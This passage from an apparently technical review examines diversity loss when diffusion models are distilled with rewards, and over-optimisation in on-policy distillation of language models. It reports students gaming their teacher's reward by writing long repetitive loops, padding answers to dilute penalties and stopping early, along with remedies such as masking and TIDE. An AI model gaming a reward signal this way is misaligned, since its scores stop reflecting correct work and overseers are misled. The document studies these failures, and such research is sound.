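| Student, DMD2 | 27.37 | 0.583 |
| Student, DMD | 28.02 | 0.566 |
| Student, DMD then PSO | 30.12 | 0.554 |
| Student, joint training, reward weight 0.1 | 30.40 | 0.560 |
| Student, joint training, reward weight 0.5 | 32.11 | 0.555 |
| Student, joint training, reward weight 1 | 32.48 | 0.527 |

Distillation with DMD lowered diversity by 0.118, and adding the reward at a weight of 0.5 lowered it by another 0.012. Distillation accounts for about 91 percent of the total drop at that weight, and 75 percent at a weight of 1.

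However, this split depends on which cause is counted first. Tuning the slow teacher with ReFL, without any distillation, lowered diversity by 0.124. If the two reductions added up, a student with both would score about 0.44 instead of 0.555. Distillation and reward training seem to remove much of the same variety, so whichever is counted first appears responsible for most of the drop in diversity.

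Diversity also falls much faster per point of reward at higher weights. Up to a weight of 0.5, LPIPS diversity fell by about 0.003 for each point gained in HPSv2.1. Between 0.5 and 1, it fell by about 0.077 per point. The same paper elsewhere gives a higher HPSv2.1 score for a weight of 1, but even with that score, the loss per point is more than 12 times the loss up to 0.5.

The size of the diversity loss from distillation is less certain. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own DMD student of SD3-Medium without a reward. Its LPIPS diversity was 0.655, compared with 0.696 for the teacher. This fall is about a third of the one Jiang and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues used ten images for each of 100 prompts, while Jiang and colleagues don't report how many they used per prompt.

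### Guidance and reward on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues also trained one-step students on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The reward was higher when DINOv2, an image-recognition network, helped assign a student's image to the right class. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to at least one real image.

| Guidance scale | Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
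| None | No | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | No | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 4 | No | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| None | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The reward alone lowered recall by 0.24, guidance at 1.5 lowered it by 0.16, and the two together lowered it by 0.40, the sum of the separate losses. This differs from the result for SD3-Medium, but the contrast may not mean much because recall and LPIPS use such different scales. Raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 4 removed most of the remaining recall without improving precision.

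### Why guidance and reward have similar effects

Jiang and colleagues call guidance and reward training "density sharpeners". Bayes' rule shows how closely related they are. In terms of score functions, guidance becomes:

$$(1+w)\,\nabla\log p(x|c) - w\,\nabla\log p(x) = \nabla\big[\log p(x|c) + w\log p(c|x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the score function of the reward-tilted distribution $p(x|c)\,e^{w\log p(c|x)}$, where the reward $\log p(c|x)$ measures how easily someone could guess the prompt from the image. (Samplers apply guidance at every noise level, so their images follow this distribution only approximately.) The ImageNet reward measures nearly the same thing. Both rewards shift probability from ambiguous pictures, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa, to typical ones.

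Tilting does not always reduce variety, because it preserves the ratio between two kinds of image that have the same reward. But a large reward weight $\beta$ turns even small differences in reward into large differences in frequency. Suppose a teacher generates two kinds of image equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. After tilting, the lower-scoring kind makes up 27 percent of the images at $\beta = 10$ and 0.7 percent at $\beta = 50$.

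### Why an accurate reward can still reduce variety

Without an anchor, the training objective is the expected reward, $\sum_o p(o)\,r(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of output $o$. A model maximises this by always producing the output with the highest reward, even if others are almost as good.

When several outputs tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal, but training still tends to favour one. For a model that chooses from a fixed list using a softmax, the gradient for an output's logit (its score before the softmax) is:

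$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\,\text{logit}(o)} = p(o)\,\big(r(o) - \bar r\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Suppose the model produces good image A 60 percent of the time, equally good image B 20 percent of the time and a bad image the other 20 percent. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.8, so the gradient is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. A gains faster only because it was already more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes mode collapse to the objective itself and proposes dividing each reward by the output's probability, which cancels the factor $p(o)$.

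*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem with an error-free reward. An agent moved around a square and earned a reward that depended on where it stopped, with four equally high peaks. After GRPO training, every run ended at one peak. The mean reward was 6.96, close to the maximum of about 7.07. An agent that stopped at each place in proportion to its reward would keep more variety, but its mean reward would be only about 3.5.

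An anchor can prevent this kind of collapse. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found that GRPO kept both groups under any positive penalty for drifting from the original model. This matches the tilted distribution, which preserves the ratio between outputs with equal rewards. Real reward models rarely produce exact ties, so the strength of the anchor matters. Distribution matching tends to drop modes on its own, so using it as the anchor may not restore variety the student has already lost.

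### What happens when users draw several images

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured what lost variety costs someone who generates several images and keeps the best. If a model satisfies a prompt with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, averaged over prompts, is:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - (1-q)^k\big]$$

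Suppose a student always succeeds on 70 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while its teacher succeeds half the time on every prompt. With one image per prompt, the student succeeds on 70 percent of prompts and the teacher on 50 percent. With two images, the teacher gets at least one success on 75 percent of prompts, and with eight on almost all of them, while the student stays at 70 percent.

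The study compared five distilled models with their slow counterparts on four benchmarks, generating 256 images per prompt. Every distilled model did better when only one image was counted, but the slow model overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as more images were included. The four exceptions all came from LCM-SDXL, which uses consistency distillation. Z-Image-Turbo, whose distillation included a reward, fell behind on every benchmark. Sana-Sprint did too, although it was distilled with consistency and adversarial losses and without a reward, so these results can't be attributed to the reward.

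In a controlled test without a reward, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student with three different losses. The students trained with DMD2 or an adversarial loss eventually fell behind the teacher as the number of images grew. The student trained with MeanFlow, which learns the teacher's average velocity along its path, stayed ahead. Stronger guidance worsened the DMD2 student's decline, but its images became less varied even at a guidance scale of 1. Repeating the test with and without a reward would show how much the reward adds to the loss of variety.

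### Methods for preserving diversity

Shekhawat and colleagues propose density-aware reward scaling, or DARS, which lowers the reward for outputs that resemble others in the same group:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i - y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ holds the features of image $i$, and $h$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Suppose three nearly identical images each have a reward of 1 and a fourth, quite different image has a reward of 0.8. Ordinary GRPO discourages the fourth because its reward is below the group's average. DARS divides the first three rewards by about 3 and leaves the fourth almost unchanged, so training favours the fourth image instead.

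In the navigation test, DARS sent between 24 and 26 percent of runs to each peak. The image experiments are less convincing. They used a language model trained to rewrite prompts for a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.4, and measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images in a set. With one language model and a reward for both attractiveness and fit to the prompt, the score on COCO prompts was 8.76 after GRPO and 13.04 with DARS. But the original generator scored 8.60, so GRPO had not reduced image variety. When the reward only required a minimum fit to the prompt, DARS raised the score from 9.47 to 20.13, but average fit fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

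*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) updates only a few denoising steps at first, including early ones, and gradually adds more. During sampling, it also drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. On one set of prompts, iADD had an LPIPS diversity of 0.769, compared with 0.762 for DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. Its CLIPScore was lower, at 0.383 against 0.389. These experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 steps. Choosing which steps to update is much more limited with a four-step student and impossible with a one-step student.

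A gated reward treats one goal as a minimum requirement instead of adding it to another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DivRL*, apply this to generating new pictures of a subject from a reference photo. With $d$ for how much the subject's structure differs from the photo and $v$ for how well its identity matches, the reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } v \ge s \\ d - \lambda(s-v)^2 & \text{if } v < s \end{cases}$$

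When trained on the diversity reward alone, the model exploited it by producing images that no longer showed the same subject, so the gate is necessary. With the gate, one measure of structural diversity rose from 0.433 to 0.453 and identity stayed about the same. This measure compares each image with the reference photo, so a model that always turned the subject to the same new angle would also count as diverse. The generator, Flux-Kontext, used 28 steps at inference.

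None of these experiments used a distilled few-step model. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a reward method on such models, including SANA-Sprint and SD-Turbo, in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. They freeze the generator and train a second model to choose its starting noise. If $g(z)$ is the image generated from noise $z$ and $r$ is the reward, the second model's target is the ordinary noise distribution multiplied by $e^{r(g(z))/\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a stronger reward. Passing noise from this target distribution through the generator gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution of images.

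Fine-tuning four-step SANA-Sprint directly with Flow-GRPO raised the target rewards but sharply reduced ImageReward and LPIPS diversity. Training a noise model instead, with the generator frozen, also raised the target rewards but better preserved ImageReward and diversity. This method can't recover variety that distillation has already removed, because the frozen generator can only produce images it could make before.

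Two other methods try to recover that variety without a reward. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026), or DP-DMD, trains the student's first step to preserve diversity and uses the DMD loss only for later steps. Tang and colleagues instead modify the student after distillation. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between images' DINOv3 features. Replacing only the first step of their SD3-Medium student with the teacher's steps raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the teacher's 0.269.

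ReSeed trains 72,192 extra parameters to imitate the teacher's first step. It reached 0.294, while PickScore fell by 0.7 percent and HPSv2.1 by 1.5 percent. Adding a reward afterwards might undo the repair, since the reward gradient can reach the first step of a few-step student.

### What LPIPS and recall miss

LPIPS does not distinguish useful variety from faults. Independent noise in each image or an occasional malformed object increases the distance between images, so a damaged student can score as more diverse. LPIPS also averages over pairs, so two tight clusters of images can score the same as an even spread.

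Other measures can give very different results for the same images. Tang and colleagues compared three of them on SD3-Medium:

| Model | DINOv3 diversity | CLIP diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.696 |
| DMD | 0.214 | 0.134 | 0.655 |
| DP-DMD | 0.282 | 0.167 | 0.666 |

DP-DMD more than restores the diversity lost in distillation as measured by DINOv3 and CLIP, but only about a quarter of it as measured by LPIPS. Jiang and colleagues might have attributed different shares of the diversity loss to distillation and reward if they had used DINOv3 features.

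Recall depends on which real images are used for comparison, and no set contains every valid image for a text prompt. It also falls when the student misses any of those images, even ugly ones that the reward was meant to discourage. It does not measure proportions, so a student that draws white dogs one time in a hundred can still count as covering them. In the navigation test, a comparison method called GFlowNet had slightly higher recall than DARS (0.996 against 0.985) but divided its runs less evenly, with between 19 and 32 percent at each peak.

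None of these scores shows which aspect of the images varies. *T-DIG* (2026) addresses this by computing the Vendi score from features that depend on a written description of one aspect. A similar test could compare students trained with and without a reward by measuring separately how much faces, camera angles and lighting vary, within and between prompts.

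## Does the same failure appear when language models are distilled?

The same failure appears in distilled language models. It can happen without a separate reward model, because the most common method uses the teacher as one. A student can learn to write text that its teacher scores highly but that is long, repetitive and mostly wrong.

### The teacher as a reward model

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own answers. It answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in that answer, given the text before it. Training raises the student's probability for a token if the teacher's is higher, and otherwise lowers it. *MiniLLM* (2023) was an early version for language models. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent open-weight models whose developers used the method.

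The loss is the same reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence as in distribution matching, but applied one token at a time. Let $h$ be the prompt and the answer so far, $a$ the next token, $q$ the student and $p$ the teacher. Then:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\log q(a|h) - \log p(a|h)\right] = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\log p(a|h)\big] + H(q)\Big)$$

The entropy $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[\log q(a|h)]$ is larger when the student spreads its probability over more tokens. Minimising the divergence means maximising a reward, $\log p(a|h)$, plus the entropy. Suppose the teacher continues a sentence with "so" 60 percent of the time and "thus" 40 percent. The reward alone would train the student to write "so" every time. With the entropy term, the best student copies the 60–40 split.

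In practice, each token $y_t$ that the student wrote gets an advantage:

$$A_t = \log p(y_t|h_t) - \log q(y_t|h_t)$$

This has much the same form as the difference of scores in distribution matching.

Training can go wrong even if the optimum is a copy of the teacher, because the student generates the text $h$ on which the teacher's probabilities depend. Most implementations also count only the immediate token and treat the text before it as fixed, so a token gets no penalty for leading to a bad passage later.

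### One success and one collapse

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a run that worked with one that failed. In the first, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by reinforcement learning from the same model that served as the student. In the second, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model that had only gone through pretraining. Each run had 100 rounds, and in each round the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 maths problems. The table shows results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

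| Teacher | Model | Correct | Mean length (tokens) | Cut off at length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | Teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| JustRL-1.5B | Student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| JustRL-1.5B | Student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
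| Qwen3-4B | Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student's accuracy rose slightly, but almost every answer continued until the program cut it off. The teacher's answers rarely do this, so the student had not learned it by imitation. The training loss converged equally smoothly in both runs, so it did not reveal the problem.

The cause was visible before training, when Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by mean advantage and divided them into ten groups. With JustRL as the teacher, higher-ranked groups had shorter answers and more correct ones. With Qwen3-4B, higher-ranked groups had longer, more repetitive answers, and almost no answers in any group were correct. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The Qwen3 teachers' scores therefore favoured repetition, but with so few correct answers, the results give little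 evidence of how the teachers would rank a correct answer against a wrong one.

Cui and colleagues then changed which answers the student could learn from. In one version, they masked every answer that reached the length limit, meaning that it contributed nothing to the loss. The student began to degenerate as before but then recovered. Mean accuracy over four sets of competition problems improved with every teacher, though only slightly with the 8-billion-parameter one:

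| Qwen3 teacher | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 10.16% | 13.24% |
| 8B | 10.41% | 10.92% |
| 30B | 10.49% | 13.07% |

With the 4B teacher, only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to the loss, but the student did better. In another version, the student first learned from worked examples, so it rarely wrote the faulty answers. This student never collapsed, and it reached 16.38 percent with the 4B teacher, although it also started from a stronger model.

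Even the successful training mainly made correct answers more frequent. When Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem, the untrained student caught up with the trained one. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve, but they gave extra attempts only to the untrained student, which biases the comparison towards that finding.

### Why repetition scores well

Yu and colleagues explain how looping text can get a high score. They distilled Qwen3-8B into the same pretrained student, and the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8 to 48.4 percent. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When they fed the teacher looping text from the student, 16 repetitions cut the divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. Given such text, the teacher continued the loop 93 percent of the time.

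This is a reasonable prediction, since text that has repeated itself 16 times will probably do so again. But it is a bad reward, because the student can lower the divergence by writing text that is easy to predict.

Averaging the advantage over an answer's tokens makes the problem worse, because the student can dilute a penalty by writing more (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*). Suppose a wrong answer of 200 tokens has a mean advantage of −0.5. Adding 1,800 filler tokens with an advantage of zero improves the mean to −0.05, but the answer is still wrong. The student can also improve the mean by writing a safe opening sentence and stopping before the difficult part. In the paper's experiments, the advantage kept rising while accuracy fell, just as a reward model's score rises in over-optimised image generators while the images get worse. Limiting the size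 of each token's advantage prevented both the padding and the early stopping.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, by subtracting the mean advantage of wrong answers from that of right ones. For their strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model tuned by reinforcement learning, the difference stayed negative and the student hardly improved. A weaker teacher with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best student. Its difference started negative but later became positive, so a single measurement before training isn't enough to reject a teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that on some tasks, teachers gave the wrong answer a higher likelihood than the right one more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this by only a few percentage points.

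Yu and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, trains only on the tokens where the student's and teacher's predictions differ most. It also limits the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, because the worst 1 percent of tokens had produced almost half of the gradient. Where the student assigns too little probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely, TIDE trains it directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. TIDE raised the student's accuracy from 6.9 percent to 20.3 percent, whereas ordinary distillation left it unchanged. After TIDE, answers averaged 7,294 tokens, compared with 22,395 after ordinary distillation.

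### Teacher hacking on a fixed dataset

In an earlier experiment, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found over-optimisation in a different kind of distillation, where the student trains repeatedly on answers that the teacher generated in advance. They call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, and define it as a student getting closer to its teacher but further from the truth that the teacher only approximates.

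The researchers used a third model, Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), as an oracle to stand in for the ground truth, as the gold model does in Gao and colleagues' curve. The oracle generated answers to real prompts, and the researchers first trained both the teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) on a small set of these answers. They then trained the student on the teacher's token probabilities for up to 50 passes through the data. On held-out prompts, they tracked the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

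When the student was trained on a fixed set of answers to summarise news articles, its distance to the teacher kept falling, while its distance to the oracle fell and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also have stopped getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. The effect appeared only after long training, not in the first one to three passes through the data.

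Having either the teacher or the student write new answers for every batch prevented the failure, and both distances kept falling. Drawing 10 percent of batches from the student's new answers was enough to stop the distance to the oracle from rising, and 50 percent removed the effect completely. If the answers had to be fixed, using more prompts with one answer each worked better than using fewer prompts with several answers each, except in translation, where the choice made almost no difference.

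This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, whose student collapsed while training entirely on its own fresh answers. The most likely explanation is that Tiapkin and colleagues' student had already learned from the oracle's answers, like the student that avoided collapse after a warm start. Its summaries were also limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for repetitive loops. Training on fresh answers prevents a student from overusing a fixed dataset, but it doesn't correct a teacher that scores bad answers highly.

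### Turning up the teacher's reward

Ordinary distillation fixes the balance between reward and entropy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, make it adjustable by introducing a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the untrained student. They treat $\log(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and give it a weight $\lambda$. The best student for a given weight is:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

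At $\lambda = 1$, this distribution is the teacher's. Above 1, it is a reward-tilted distribution like the one derived for images, with $\lambda - 1$ in place of the reward weight $\beta$, and the student amplifies the teacher's differences from the reference.

With a maths teacher that scored 46.0 percent, ordinary distillation produced a student that scored 46.5 percent, and a small exaggeration ($\lambda = 1.25$) raised the student's score to 48.0 percent. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to hacking, since some tokens have a very large ratio of teacher to reference probability for no good reason. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 1 percent and the reference gives it 0.01 percent, $\lambda = 1.5$ multiplies the teacher's probability by 10 before rescaling.

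### Adding a separate reward

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, which gives a reward that doesn't depend on the teacher. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, compared several ways of using one. The table shows mean accuracy on eight maths benchmarks, with the same 4-billion-parameter teacher for both students:

| Training | 4B student | 1.7B student |
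|---|---|---|
| Teacher, for comparison | 64.16 | 64.16 |
| Distillation only | 64.71 | 50.88 |
| Checker's reward added to the loss | 64.75 | 50.97 |
| Teacher's reward turned up by a fixed amount | 65.25 | 52.34 |
| VOPD | 66.38 | 53.32 |

Simply adding the checker's reward made almost no difference. The checker gives one result for a whole answer, while the teacher gives a signal for every token. The teacher had also already gone through reinforcement learning, so the checker's reward may have added little.

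VOPD, the paper's own method, uses the checker to set how much weight to give the teacher's reward. For each prompt, the student generates four answers, and VOPD computes the correlation $c$ between the checker's results and the teacher's reward. The student's target is the distribution above with $\lambda - 1$ replaced by $0.25c$. The student therefore goes beyond the teacher when the teacher's reward is higher for correct answers, and moves back towards the reference when it is higher for wrong ones.

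The checker accounts for only part of the improvement. Increasing the teacher's reward by a fixed amount, without a checker, gave about a third of VOPD's gain for the larger student and 60 percent for the smaller one. For about 65 percent of prompts in the smaller student's training, all four answers were right or all four were wrong. No correlation can be calculated for those prompts, so VOPD used the fixed amount. Raising the 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the larger student's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.33 to 71.88 percent, so this reward can also be too strong.

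*Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) chooses the training signal for each prompt based on a group of eight answers. If some are right and some are wrong, the student learns from a checker. If all eight are wrong, the checker can't rank them, so the student learns from a teacher instead.

### How language differs from images

In both fields, training relies on a proxy to score outputs that it has never scored well. Looping answers are unlike a language teacher's training data, just as the nearly motionless videos of distributional escape are unlike a video reward model's. Starting with a better student also helps in both fields. Few-step image generators need a period of plain distillation before the reward becomes reliable, and the warm start helped Cui and colleagues' student in a similar way.

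The remedy that works best for images, keeping the distillation loss on, is harder to apply to language. An image student usually has a separate reward model, and the teacher keeps the student from over-optimising that reward. In on-policy distillation the same teacher supplies the reward, so the distillation loss is not an independent restraint. The language methods here also have no equivalent of the fresh noise that distribution matching adds to the student's images, and the teacher's probabilities depend directly on the student's faulty text.

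Some image faults have no direct counterpart in text. Tokens are discrete, so a student can't add a faint pattern that changes the score without changing the words. Text also has no decoder to pass a gradient through and no resizing to hide noise, since the teacher receives the same tokens as the reader. However, a language model can dilute a penalty by making its output longer, which an image generator can't do because its images have a fixed size.

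The largest practical difference is that a program can check the answers to many language tasks, so researchers can see accuracy fall while the teacher's reward rises without paying people to compare outputs. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, a simple length limit identified most of the faulty answers. Image benchmarks such as GenEval check only a few properties and don't detect an ugly style. Checking only the final answer can also miss errors. Cui and colleagues read some of their trained students' solutions and found three problems where the final answer was correct but the reasoning was invalid.
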